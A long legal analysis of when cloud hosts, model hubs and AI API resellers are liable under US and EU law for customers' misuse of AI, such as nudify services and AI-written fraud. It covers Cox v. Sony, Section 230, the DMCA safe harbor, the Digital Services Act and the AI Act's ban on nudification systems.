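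Justice Sonia Sotomayor's separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox* decision, joined by Justice Jackson, is the best guide to how a provider would fare under this test. They agreed that Cox should win but objected to limiting contributory liability to inducing infringement or tailoring a service to it. They would have applied aiding-and-abetting liability to copyright too. In their view, a court can sometimes infer from what a defendant knew that it intended to help. For example, if you give somebody a gun knowing for certain that he will shoot a person with it, you may be liable even if you would rather he did not.

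Cox did not know enough for that inference. It could learn from a notice which connection someone had used, but not whether the infringer was a parent, a child or a neighbor. Some connections belonged to regional internet companies with thousands of customers. Sotomayor compared those companies to the distributors in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), which bought guns from manufacturers and sold them to dealers, some of whom supplied Mexican drug cartels. The manufacturers knew that some illegal sales took place, but Mexico had not plausibly alleged that they knew which dealers were responsible. The Court held that the complaint did not plausibly allege that the manufacturers were accomplices.

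The cloud host in case A could easily know more than Cox did. A single operator controls the server account, and the account exists to run a nudify service. Once the host receives a detailed and credible complaint, it knows fairly well what the customer will do with next month's computing time. It does not know the customer's real name, but that should matter little, since the person who hands over the gun need not know the shooter's name either. The host's machines also generate the images, which is a much closer connection to the harm than Twitter had to the attack in Istanbul. Of the claims in this section, aiding and abetting is probably the most promising against a host that ignores such a complaint. The claim is weak before any complaint arrives, because renting out servers is a routine service and the host may not know what is on them.

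A hub's position is more like that of the gun manufacturers. It may know that some of the people who download a model will abuse it, but not which ones. A plaintiff would then have to prove "pervasive, systemic, and culpable assistance", in the words of *Taamneh*. Leaving up a general-purpose image model falls well short of that, but promoting a model on the hub's front page as a way to digitally undress strangers might meet the standard.

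The reseller in case B may handle every message the fraudster writes without knowing that any of them is a lie. If a bank traces a batch of scam messages to one account, and the reseller reads the report but leaves the account open, the reseller is in a similar position to the warned host. The model's developer is one step further back and resembles Cox serving a regional internet company, since it may know only that one of the reseller's customers is a fraudster. The comparison isn't perfect, because the text of each request passes through the developer's computers, whereas Cox had only a notice about a connection.

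Commentators disagree about whether aiding and abetting survives in copyright law. Mondaq's *What the Supreme Court Ruling in Cox v. Sony Means* (2026) suggests that the decision may have foreclosed it, while Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) says future plaintiffs may still try it. The majority wrote that plaintiffs can show intent "only" by inducement or tailoring, which leaves little room for a third method.

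### Carelessness

Negligence is a separate route, and strictly speaking not secondary liability, because the provider is liable for its own carelessness. The plaintiff must show that the provider owed her a duty of reasonable care and breached it, and that the breach caused her a kind of harm for which courts award damages in negligence. She does not have to show that the provider knew about a particular customer. It may be enough that a reasonable company would have foreseen the misuse, which makes negligence attractive to plaintiffs when the customer is anonymous.

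The other elements are harder to prove. American courts generally do not require a business to protect strangers from its customers unless it has a special relationship with either, such as a landlord's with a tenant. One exception is negligent entrustment, which applies when someone gives a thing to a person they have reason to know will use it dangerously, such as lending a car to a drunk friend. A host that keeps renting servers to a nudify operator after a credible complaint is somewhat like the car's owner, but a hub that offers the same file to everyone is not, because it has no particular recipient in mind.

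Causation is also difficult to prove. The host can argue that the operator would have rented servers elsewhere, or that the operator's deliberate wrongdoing, not the rental, was the real cause of the harm. Courts are less receptive to the second argument when the risk of such wrongdoing is what made the host's conduct careless.

The type of harm also matters. Many courts refuse damages for purely financial losses caused by carelessness, a serious obstacle for the fraud victims in case B. Limits on compensation for emotional distress without physical injury could defeat a claim in case A. These rules vary by state. *Cox* does not change them, but providers will surely cite it to argue that they should not have to police their customers.

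### Trademark law still has a knowledge test

The leading trademark case, *Inwood Laboratories v. Ives Laboratories* (1982), concerned generic drugs that looked like a branded one. The Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is contributorily liable if it intentionally induces infringement, or if it continues to supply its product to someone it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing. Courts have since applied this rule to services. Ochoa observes that, apart from the words "reason to know", the continued-supply test is virtually identical to the standard the Court has now rejected for copyright.

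Courts disagree about how much a provider must know. In *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), a federal appeals court in New York required knowledge of specific listings or sellers, so eBay was not liable merely for knowing that some people sold fake Tiffany jewelry on its site. Cases about flea markets and shopping malls have sometimes required less. Bernstein and colleagues quote one where the court thought a jury could reasonably expect a landlord to check 130 booths for counterfeit eyewear after a general warning.

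*Louis Vuitton v. Akanoc Solutions* (2011) is the closest precedent for a cloud host. Akanoc rented server space and internet addresses to customers including sellers of counterfeit Louis Vuitton goods, and kept their sites online despite repeated complaints. The Ninth Circuit upheld a verdict against it for contributory trademark infringement. Louis Vuitton had to show only that Akanoc knew or should have known what its customers were doing, not that it intended to help them. The jury also found Akanoc liable for contributory copyright infringement, a claim that would be much harder to win on the same facts today.

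Bernstein and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, think *Cox* will probably put pressure on the trademark rule. Judges developed both doctrines from the same common-law materials, and a provider has the same difficulty policing its customers whichever kind of intellectual property they infringe. The Court also described the trademark test as the narrower of the two in *Sony*, but after *Cox* the copyright test appears to be narrower. However, *Inwood* is itself a Supreme Court decision, which *Cox* did not mention, and *Sony* expressly declined to use the trademark test in a copyright case. Lower courts therefore still have to apply *Inwood*. In July 2026, a federal court in Washington dismissed a claim against a commercial landlord in *Pepaj v. Barcode* without deciding whether trademark plaintiffs must now satisfy *Cox*.

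Trademark law will rarely help the people pictured in case A against the host or the hub, because a fake nude does not usually misuse a brand. It could matter more in case B, where a bank may have a trademark claim if the fraudster's messages carry its name. A reseller that keeps serving the fraudster's account after the bank has identified it would be continuing to supply a known infringer. The customers who lost their savings could not bring that claim, because the trademark belongs to the bank.

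### Proving a wrong by an unknown person

Under these doctrines the plaintiff does not have to name or sue the direct wrongdoer. The record companies sued Cox without suing its subscribers, whom they had identified only by internet address. But a plaintiff who relies on secondary liability must still prove that somebody committed the underlying wrong, and some wrongs are much easier to prove than others when the wrongdoer is unknown.

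| Underlying wrong | What the plaintiff must prove about the unknown person |
|---|---|
| Copyright infringement | He copied or distributed a protected work without permission. His intentions do not matter |
| Trademark infringement | He used the mark commercially in a way likely to confuse people. Intent is usually unnecessary |
| Fraud | He made a false statement, knowing it was false or not caring, to get the victim to rely on it, and she lost money by relying on it |
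| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | His conduct was outrageous, he meant to cause severe distress or recklessly ignored the risk, and he caused it |

A court can infer an unknown person's intent from what he did. For example, it could conclude that someone who posed as a bank and emptied an account meant to deceive, even without knowing his name. Copyright plaintiffs who cannot locate the user have a different problem. The US copyright statute generally does not cover copying that takes place wholly abroad, so they would have to show that some of the infringement happened in the United States, perhaps because the cloud host's servers are there.

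Anonymity also makes it harder to prove what the provider knew, but how much harder depends on how the user is hidden. A false name on a cloud account adds only modest difficulty, because the host can still connect a complaint to one customer and cut off his access. Proof is harder if thousands of people share a reseller's account, since a complaint about the account may not show which of them is responsible. In case C, a hub may have no account to examine and may learn of the abuse only long after the download.

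Trademark law requires the least proof of what the defendant knew. Bernstein and colleagues cite a ruling that a defendant need not know who the infringer is if it can stop the infringement without affecting legitimate conduct. They also cite one that held a New York landlord liable even though it did not know which vendor sold the counterfeits, because it had deliberately avoided finding out. Courts in several areas of law accept such willful blindness as a substitute for knowledge. Ochoa explains that the Supreme Court's definition in patent cases requires the defendant to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A host that never inspects its customers' servers probably does not meet that definition, but one that instructs its staff not to open complaints might.

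### When no person is at fault

A model can produce something harmful that no human intended. Suppose a small shop uses a reseller's service to run an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, to answer customers. The agent generates a false story about a product recall, which leads a customer to pay for a replacement she does not need. The shop's owner knew nothing about it and did not intend to deceive anybody, and the model cannot commit fraud because it is not a legal person. Since nobody committed fraud, the aiding-and-abetting claim against the reseller fails, no matter how much the reseller knew about the model's behavior.

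The result can be different for wrongs that do not depend on intent. If a user innocently asks for a picture and the model reproduces a copyrighted photograph, the user may be a direct infringer. Secondary liability is then possible in theory, although after *Cox* the plaintiff would still have to show that the provider induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to it. The provider might also be a direct infringer, if a court decides that its system made the copy. Many courts require some "volitional conduct" by a direct infringer, which roughly means that it caused the copying by its own act. Rub thinks courts may relax that requirement now that contributory liability is so hard to prove.

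The shop's customer would have to sue someone for their own wrongdoing. She could claim that the shop was careless in letting the agent speak for it, or that the developer or reseller supplied a defective product. But her loss is purely financial, so in many states either claim might fail for the same reason as a negligence claim by the fraud victims in case B.

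## When do American safe harbors protect hosts of AI?

A victim in case A could lose even if she proved that a cloud host knowingly helped a nudify operator by ignoring her complaint. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act blocks many claims against companies that carry other people's content, even if the companies know it is harmful. Copyright has a separate safe harbor, section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which protects only providers that meet its conditions. Congress wrote both laws in the 1990s with stored and transmitted material in mind. AI models generate new material, and courts have not settled whether a company that runs a model is carrying somebody else's content.

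### How the two safe harbors came about

In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court in New York compared the online service CompuServe to a bookshop. It held that CompuServe was not liable for defamatory statements in a newsletter it carried without reviewing, because it neither knew nor had reason to know about them. Four years later, in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, a New York state court treated a rival service as a publisher because it removed offensive posts from its message boards and advertised that it did so. Prodigy could therefore be liable for an anonymous user's claim that a brokerage firm had committed fraud. Under these rulings, a service risked more liability if it moderated its boards than if it ignored them.

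Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 largely to remove that penalty, but it was unclear whether a provider could still be liable, as a bookshop could, after someone told it about a harmful post. Kenneth Zeran's case against America Online tested this. An anonymous user had advertised T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Zeran's telephone number, and Zeran received many threats. He complained, but similar posts kept appearing. In 1997 the Fourth Circuit rejected his argument that his complaints had made the company liable. The judges expected that such liability would lead providers to delete whatever anyone complained about and discourage them from looking for problems themselves.

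Congress nevertheless chose a notice rule for copyright in the 1998 DMCA. A web host may therefore lose its DMCA protection by ignoring a complaint that a stored picture infringes copyright, though it can keep its Section 230 protection after ignoring a complaint that the same picture is defamatory.

### What Section 230 covers

Under the text of Section 230, in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, a company has a defense if three things are true:

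1. It provides or uses an "interactive computer service", which includes any service that gives multiple users access to a server.
2. The claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information.
3. Somebody else provided that information.

Cloud hosts, model hubs and API resellers should all count as interactive computer services. Brannon and Holmes (2024), in *Section 230*, cite rulings that apply the term to web hosts, internet service providers and employers that give their staff computers.

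A claim treats a company as a publisher if it concerns decisions such as whether to post or remove someone's content. Plaintiffs can sometimes avoid treating the company as a publisher by suing over the design of its own product. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), for example, the Ninth Circuit allowed parents to sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and had allegedly encouraged their sons to drive dangerously fast. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that such design claims have sometimes gone ahead, while claims that depend on publishing still face strong Section 230 defenses.

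The last element is the hardest to meet when AI is involved. A person or company responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information counts as a provider of it. A company that helped create the unlawful content therefore cannot use this defense, even if a user created most of it.

Section 230 does not protect hosts from federal criminal prosecution, intellectual property claims, claims under communications privacy law or certain sex-trafficking claims. Trademark claims like Louis Vuitton's against Akanoc therefore fall outside its protection. Section 230 does override inconsistent state laws. The privacy, negligence and aiding-and-abetting claims in case A normally arise under state law, so a host can raise Section 230 against all of them.

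Courts disagree about whether the intellectual property exception covers the right of publicity, a state-law right to control commercial use of one's likeness. The Ninth Circuit limits the exception to federal law, but the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and neighboring states, allowed a television newscaster to bring a publicity claim against Facebook over an advertisement that used her photograph. If a nudify service used someone's picture in its advertising, that person might therefore have a claim in Pennsylvania that would fail in California.

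Section 230 also protects a provider that removes material it considers objectionable, if it acts in good faith. A cloud host that cuts off the operator of a nudify service therefore has little reason to fear a lawsuit from that operator.

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that Section 230 is a defense to liability, not an immunity from being sued. Masnick (2026) argues in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230* that this removes the law's main benefit, ending weak cases early. A judge can still dismiss a case at the start if Section 230 plainly applies. But a company that loses its early motion usually can't appeal until the case ends, so a small model hub may settle a case it would have won.

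### When a service helps create content

Many courts ask whether the defendant made a "material contribution" to what was unlawful about the content. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with a Ninth Circuit case about Roommates.com, a roommate-finding site. Section 230 protected the site even if users wrote discriminatory preferences in an open text box, but it did not protect search and email systems that the site had designed to limit listings by sex, sexual orientation and whether someone had children.

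In *FTC v. Accusearch*, a website sold confidential telephone records that it had paid researchers to obtain. The court held that the site had helped to develop the unlawful content and so was not protected. But Google kept its protection when an automated search excerpt wrongly suggested that a man had been involved in a child indecency case. Google had removed some spaces and changed the font, but these changes were not what made the excerpt defamatory.

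A cloud host that stores a customer's website is usually well within Section 230. In case A, the host did not write the operator's pages or choose his pictures, so Section 230 should protect it from a claim that it published them, however many complaints it has ignored. This greatly weakens the aiding-and-abetting claim, which otherwise looks promising.

The victim's best reply is that she is not suing over publication. A nudify service may send each image to one paying user and post nothing publicly. She could argue that the host's wrong was renting out the chips that made the image. The host would answer that her claim still depends on what the service's images show. Her argument is stronger against a company that only rents out computing power than against one that also hosts the site, but whether it would succeed is unsettled.

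A model hub that only stores uploaded weights has a similar defense, because the uploader provided the file. Section 230 does not define "information", so a plaintiff could argue that weights are a product. A useful comparison is *Diep v. Apple* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred a negligence claim by customers who had lost cryptocurrency to a fake wallet app from Apple's store.

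A hub has weaker protection if it works with uploaders on the features that make a model harmful. EZ Lynk, which Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* describes as a type of app store, lets drivers install software that changes how their vehicles run. The US government sued because some of that software disabled emissions controls. In August 2025 the Second Circuit allowed the case to proceed because the complaint alleged that EZ Lynk had collaborated with the developers of the emissions-disabling software. A hub that helped an uploader improve an add-on for digitally undressing people would face the same problem.

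Recommending a model is less clearly a contribution. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) contrasts a Second Circuit decision that protected Facebook's automated suggestions with *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), in which the Third Circuit refused to protect TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous "Blackout Challenge" video to a child. A hub's list of trending models could therefore be protected in New York but not in New Jersey.

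### Is AI output the user's content or the provider's?

A model's output is arguably the user's content because it responds to the user's prompt. The Congressional Research Service quotes a commentator who wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT was "entirely driven by third-party input", meaning users' requests and public text from the internet. Courts have protected search engines that assemble excerpts from other sites, and two trial courts protected automatic search suggestions. Like those suggestions, a language model's output comes from predicting likely words, and the same process produces lawful and unlawful text. On this view, the model is a neutral tool, like the text box on Roommates.com.

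The opposing argument is that a model can produce a sentence or picture that no person has made before. According to GZERO Media, Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 hearing that such output goes beyond selecting or analyzing content and so falls outside Section 230. A Daily Journal article draws on law professor Eugene Volokh's reply to the point about training data, which is that people also build their sentences from words and patterns they have encountered, and nobody thinks this excuses them from liability for defamation.

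Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) quotes Goldman's suggestion that the law might treat the model and the user as "some kind of co-creators". That would probably defeat the defense, because a company that is responsible "in part" for content counts as a provider of it.

The material-contribution test gives AI companies a better argument when a user deliberately asks for something unlawful. If a chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a real person, the defamatory content comes from the model. But if the fraudster in case B asks for a message claiming to come from a bank, the false claim is his and the model only puts it into words. Fake nudes are harder for the provider to defend because the model generates the naked body, even though the user supplies the photograph and the request.

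Recent rulings favor plaintiffs, though only at an early stage. Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, sued Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook that used his likeness. In 2024 a federal court in California let the case proceed because Meta's advertising tools might have contributed enough to the advertisements for Meta to lose protection. The same court took a similar approach in *Bouck v. Meta* in March 2026. In *Ryan v. X*, it protected the use of generative AI to moderate posts, which is very different from using it to produce them.

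Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers writing about *Bouck*, point out that the label "creator" could make it much easier to hold a platform liable for false advertising. A plaintiff would only need to show that the platform provided the tool that generated the advertisement, whereas holding it liable for helping someone else's false advertising would require showing that it knew its tool was being used that way. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that *Bouck* does not bind other courts and that the Ninth Circuit may never affirm it.

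Some AI companies seem to doubt that Section 230 protects them. Pete Furlong, a policy researcher at the Center for Humane Technology, told Fortune (2025) that Character.AI, a chatbot company, had not raised Section 230 in a lawsuit over its product. A suit by three Tennessee teenagers against xAI, the maker of Grok, could clarify whether the defense applies, according to *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors* (Miller, 2026).

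Safe harbor protection is much less certain for a hub that runs models on its own machines than for one that only stores them. Suppose a visitor to a model's page uploads a photograph and types a request for a new picture. The hub can argue that a third party supplied the model and the visitor supplied everything else, but the hub's own computers made the picture. Its defense would be stronger if it ran every uploaded model automatically, and weaker if it had selected this model, written its default instructions or charged extra for it.

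A reseller might have a better defense than the developer whose model it sells. Section 230 requires only that somebody other than the defendant provided the information. If a court decides that the output is the developer's content, a reseller that passes it on unchanged could argue that it is carrying another company's information. That argument fails if the reseller adds hidden instructions that steer the model toward the unlawful result. It also may not help much in case B, because the reseller gave the text to the fraudster, who sent it to the victims himself. A claim that the reseller helped him may therefore not treat the reseller as a publisher.

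### How the copyright safe harbor works

Section 512, in the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, protects four functions. A company can perform several of them, and each has its own conditions.

| Function | Company likely to perform it | Does it have to act on a takedown notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Transmitting data | Internet access firm | No |
| Making temporary copies to speed up delivery | Content delivery network | Only if the original site has removed the material or a court has ordered its removal |
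| Storing material for users | Cloud host or model hub | Yes |
| Linking to material | Search engine | Yes, by removing the link |

To use notice and takedown, a copyright owner writes to the provider's registered agent, identifies the work and says where the infringing material is. A provider that stores the material must then promptly remove it or disable access to it. It must also act if it learns of obvious infringement some other way, and it loses protection if it profits directly from infringement that it can control. It does not have to monitor its customers.

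If the customer sends a counter-notice, the provider restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner goes to court. But the customer has to give their name, address and telephone number in the counter-notice and accept the authority of an American court, so an operator cannot properly use it and stay anonymous.

A provider must also have, and reasonably carry out, a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances". Cox had lost its safe harbor in an earlier case because it did not seriously enforce its policy. Section 512 does not require a provider to check who its customers are, so the nudify operator in case A can return with a new email address and a clean record.

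Even when section 512 protects a provider from damages, a court can order it to close a particular account or block particular material.

Section 512 protects four functions, and generating new content is not one of them. A reseller that returns an infringing image therefore has no obvious protection, and neither does a hub that runs the model itself. If either company also saves the image in a user's gallery, the safe harbor may cover the storage but not the generation. *From safe harbours to AI harbours* (Lin and Guan, 2025) adds that notice and takedown suits stable files that a copyright owner can find. AI output often goes straight to one user, so the owner may never see it or have a web address to put in a notice.

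Lin and Guan propose a new safe harbor with different duties for data suppliers, developers and the companies that deploy models. Developers would have to curate their training data, limit memorization and watermark output, while deployers would filter output, handle complaints and act against repeat infringers. These duties make more sense than asking a reseller to take down a picture it no longer has. But a hub that only stores other people's weights does not clearly fit any of the three roles, and it could not filter the output of a model that a user has downloaded.

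### Getting a name from the provider

Section 512 also gives copyright owners an unusually quick way to identify a customer. The owner sends a court clerk a copy of the takedown notice, a proposed subpoena and a sworn statement of purpose. If the papers are in order, the clerk must issue the subpoena without a judge deciding whether the claim is strong. The provider then has to disclose whatever identifying information it has.

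These subpoenas work only against some providers. In *In re Subpoena Internet Subscribers*, the Ninth Circuit refused to allow them against a company that merely transmits data, because such a company has nothing to take down. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Service Providers Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* describes *RIAA v. Verizon*, in which the D.C. Circuit had already reached the same result.

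In case A, a woman who took the original selfie could probably use the procedure against a host that stores the fake image, but the host might have only a false name to give her. She would also have to swear to use the information only to protect rights under copyright law, even if her real complaint is about privacy. In case C, a subpoena to the hub could at most identify the person who uploaded the model, not the colleague who downloaded it and made the picture. A subpoena to the site where he posted the picture would be more useful.

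### Can model weights infringe copyright?

A hub's duties under section 512 depend partly on whether a file of weights can be infringing "material", a word the statute does not define. The simplest case is a stolen model. After the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023, Meta sent takedown notices to sites that carried them. The basis for those notices depends on Meta owning a copyright in the weights, which is open to dispute because a computer calculates them during training.

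A photographer or novelist would have to argue that the weights contain a copy of her work. Some models can reproduce training material closely, and although weights are only numbers, copyright law covers copies that people can perceive only with a machine's help. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that artists could proceed with a claim that Stable Diffusion itself contained protected elements of their work, but he did not decide whether it did.

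The argument seems strongest for a small add-on that reliably reproduces a few photographs, and weakest for a large general model that retains nothing recognizable from the complainant's work. Section 512 also lets a copyright owner complain about material that is "the subject of infringing activity", but it would be a stretch to apply those words to every model that somebody could use to infringe. Under that reading, a single notice could remove a model that thousands of people use lawfully, while leaving every downloaded copy in place.

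### Why comply after *Cox*?

A safe harbor matters less if the provider would not have been liable anyway. CircleID's *No Safe Harbor* argues that the *Cox* decision left the DMCA's protection with no practical effect, because a provider of a service with substantial lawful uses can now avoid liability by not encouraging infringement. This is nearly right for the contributory liability of internet access firms.

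Companies that store files have more to lose without the DMCA's protection, because copyright owners can still sue them for direct infringement. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* points out that the DMCA protects against those claims too, and that a provider that has complied has a better chance of ending a case early. Compliance is also fairly inexpensive. A reseller has much less to gain from complying, because section 512 would not cover the output it generates, however carefully it handled complaints.

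### Bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had neither repealed Section 230 nor excluded AI from it. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to exclude AI in 2023, but Fortune reports that Senator Ted Cruz's objection blocked it. The bill would have removed Section 230 protection for claims involving a service's own "use or provision" of generative AI. It would clearly have applied to resellers, and a plaintiff could have argued that a hub provides generative AI when it offers weights for download. A cloud host that rents out general-purpose chips would have had a better chance of keeping its Section 230 defense.

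Senator Lindsey Graham and nine colleagues from both parties introduced the *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), which would repeal Section 230 two years after becoming law. The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on changing Section 230 in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Revisits Liability Law as Tech Industry Battles in Court* (2026), but PolicyRisk's *Sunset Section 230 Act* lists the bill only as introduced. A House bill, the *Sunset To Reform Section 230 Act* (2025), would end Section 230's effect after December 31, 2026. It also appears to have stalled after its introduction.

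Repealing Section 230 would matter most to a cloud host that had ignored a credible complaint, because the statute is its best defense to the aiding-and-abetting claim in case A. The victim would still have to prove that claim, and Brannon and Holmes note that the First Amendment might on its own block some suits over hosting other people's speech. A reseller would lose less, since its Section 230 defense is already doubtful.

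A narrower proposal from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin has a better chance of passing soon. It would let victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reported on November 17 that the bill was part of a proposed amendment to the Senate's annual defense bill. If Congress does not pass the proposal before the session ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it without Durbin, who is retiring.

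## What do hosts owe under European and British law?

A cloud host in the European Union loses its main legal protection if it ignores a credible complaint about a nudify service, whereas Section 230 might still protect a host in the United States. The EU rule is in the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on companies that carry or store other people's content. The rule resembles the American copyright safe harbor but covers every kind of illegal content, including fake nudes and fraud.

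### Protected until it knows

Under the DSA, hosting means storing information that a customer provides, at the customer's request. The host is not liable for the information as long as it does not actually know that the information is illegal. To avoid paying damages, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality obvious. Once it finds out, it must promptly remove the material or block access to it.

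Hosts must give people an easy way to send notices. A notice counts as knowledge if a careful host could see from it, without a detailed legal examination, that the material is illegal. In case A, if a woman sent the host the address of the nudify site and the fake picture of herself, her notice would probably meet that test. There is no fixed deadline for removal. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a study of sexual deepfakes of members of the European Parliament, contrasts this with new American and British rules that require removal of such images within 48 hours.

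A host can also lose protection by taking an active role. In *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held that eBay could not claim the exemption from liability for listings it had helped sellers improve or promote. But in a 2021 case about YouTube, the Court held that automatic indexing and recommendations did not by themselves give the company knowledge of particular illegal videos. A model hub is therefore probably safe if its software ranks models by popularity, but not if its staff help an uploader advertise a model that undresses people in photos.

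EU law bars governments from requiring a host to monitor everything it stores. A host that chooses to search for illegal content keeps its protection from liability, but it then knows about whatever it finds and has to act on it.

A host that loses the exemption is liable only if the victim has a claim under national law, and those laws differ between countries. Courts can order a host to remove content or identify a customer even when the exemption protects it from damages.

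The DSA requires identity checks only from online marketplaces, where consumers buy from independent traders. Before a trader can sell, the marketplace must collect their contact details, payment account details and a copy of an identity document or its electronic equivalent, and make a reasonable effort to check them. Marketplaces run by small companies are exempt. The rule could apply to a large hub where creators sell models to consumers, but not to one that only offers free downloads. It does not apply to a cloud host, because the host sells its own service. The operator in case A can therefore rent servers under a false name without the host breaking this rule.

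### Which AI services are hosts?

In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) examine how the DSA applies to ChatGPT. They accept that its answers fall outside the definition of hosting, because a user requests an answer but does not provide it. Hacker and colleagues made the same argument in 2023 and added that a company that generates content is even less neutral than one that promotes its users' content.

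The user does provide the prompts, which OpenAI stores so that conversations can continue. Lorente and Gardhouse think this makes ChatGPT a host of the prompts. That is debatable, since few people who ask a chatbot a question think they are asking for storage. Lorente and Gardhouse have a stronger argument about custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with their own instructions and files, and can share with the public. The argument is stronger because these users deliberately store something for others to use.

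A model hub stores weights that users upload, so it should count as a host of those files. If it also runs a model on its own machines, the hosting exemption probably does not cover the images the model generates. An API reseller has a weaker claim to the exemption, because it mostly sells newly generated output.

The DSA's preamble lists cloud computing and web hosting as examples of hosting, so in case A the exemption should cover the operator's site and software. It probably covers the pictures too, since they come from the customer's software and not from anything the host designed.

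### Anonymous advertisements and data protection

On August 1, 2018, an unidentified person posted an advertisement on publi24.ro, a Romanian marketplace, saying that a woman was offering sexual services. It included her photographs and telephone number. The site's owner, Russmedia Digital, removed the advertisement within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it.

A Romanian court awarded the woman €7,000. An appeal court reversed the award because it considered Russmedia a mere host, and a higher court then asked the EU's Court of Justice for guidance. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025) explains that Russmedia was a "controller" of the personal data in the advertisement, meaning that it shared responsibility for how and why the data became public. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the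 EU's main privacy law, a marketplace in that position must:

1. identify advertisements that contain sensitive data, such as data about someone's sex life, before publishing them;
2. check whether the advertiser is the person described;
3. if not, refuse to publish unless that person has explicitly consented or another GDPR exception applies;
4. take measures to stop other sites from copying such advertisements.

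Russmedia could not avoid these duties by relying on the hosting exemption, which was then in an older directive. Reed Smith, a law firm, reads the judgment as applying equally to the DSA's exemption and notes that it shifts attention from removing material to preventing its publication. Prompt removal would have been enough under the DSA. A site can hardly comply with the judgment without screening every advertisement to find the sensitive ones.

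The reach of the Russmedia ruling is uncertain. Fritz and Pfleger (2025) argue that it could affect any platform that lets users post personal data and makes money from spreading it. But the Court relied partly on Russmedia's terms, which let the company copy, distribute and modify advertisements for its own purposes. A hub with narrower terms could argue that its case is different.

The judgment most plausibly applies to a hub if a listing names a real woman and displays sexual sample images of her. The Court treated the contents of the advertisement in the Romanian case as sensitive even though they were false, so it should not matter that the images are fake. A hub bound by the judgment would need to know who uploaded the listing and whether the woman had agreed. The same duties would be much harder to apply to a general-purpose image model, which does not obviously contain sensitive data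 about any particular person. European privacy regulators said in December 2024 that whether a model contains personal data depends on the individual model.

The cloud host in case A faces less legal risk. It normally processes data on its customer's instructions, which makes it a "processor" with narrower duties under the GDPR, and it does not decide what the operator publishes.

### The ban on nudification systems

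Since December 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban comes from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which restricts placing such systems on the EU market, putting them into service and using them.

The ban applies to a provider, roughly the company that develops a system or supplies it under its own name, if the system is intended to make such images. It also applies if such images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer, meaning someone who uses the system, breaks the ban only by using it for the purpose of making such images.

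The regulation's preamble suggests safeguards including cleaner training data, training a model to refuse, filtering its output and responding to reports of misuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. A provider that keeps control of its system through a website may also have to monitor and report misuse. If users find a way around the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, for example as open source. A developer therefore probably does not have to recall downloaded weights when it has no way to do so, but it cannot ignore safeguards before release.

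Some companies that help make a nudify service possible are not providers or deployers:

| Party | Does the ban cover it? |
|---|---|
| Operator of the nudify service in case A | Yes, because making these images is the purpose of the system |
| Developer of a general-purpose image model | Yes, if it releases a working system that readily makes such images and lacks adequate safeguards |
| Hub that only stores weights | Probably not. Someone else supplies the file, and the AI Act distinguishes a model from a complete AI system |
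| Hub that runs models for visitors | Possibly, especially if it offers the service under its own name |
| Reseller with its own image app | Probably, if the app lacks adequate safeguards |
| Cloud host | Not merely for renting out servers |
| Person at home in case C | Probably not, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. Criminal law may still apply |

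The hardest question for open-weight developers may be what counts as "significant technical modification". The first public version of Stable Diffusion had a filter for sexual images that users could disable with a small code change. A regulator could reasonably call that change insignificant. Adding a separately trained undressing model is a larger change, but it may take only a few clicks with a ready-made file. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models and "gateway" sites that direct visitors to nudify tools.

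The ban could affect the cloud host indirectly. The DSA treats information connected with an illegal service as illegal content, so a complaint can now concern the nudify service itself, and the complainant would no longer need to prove that a particular picture was unlawful. If the host then did nothing, it could lose its exemption even if it had not broken the AI Act.

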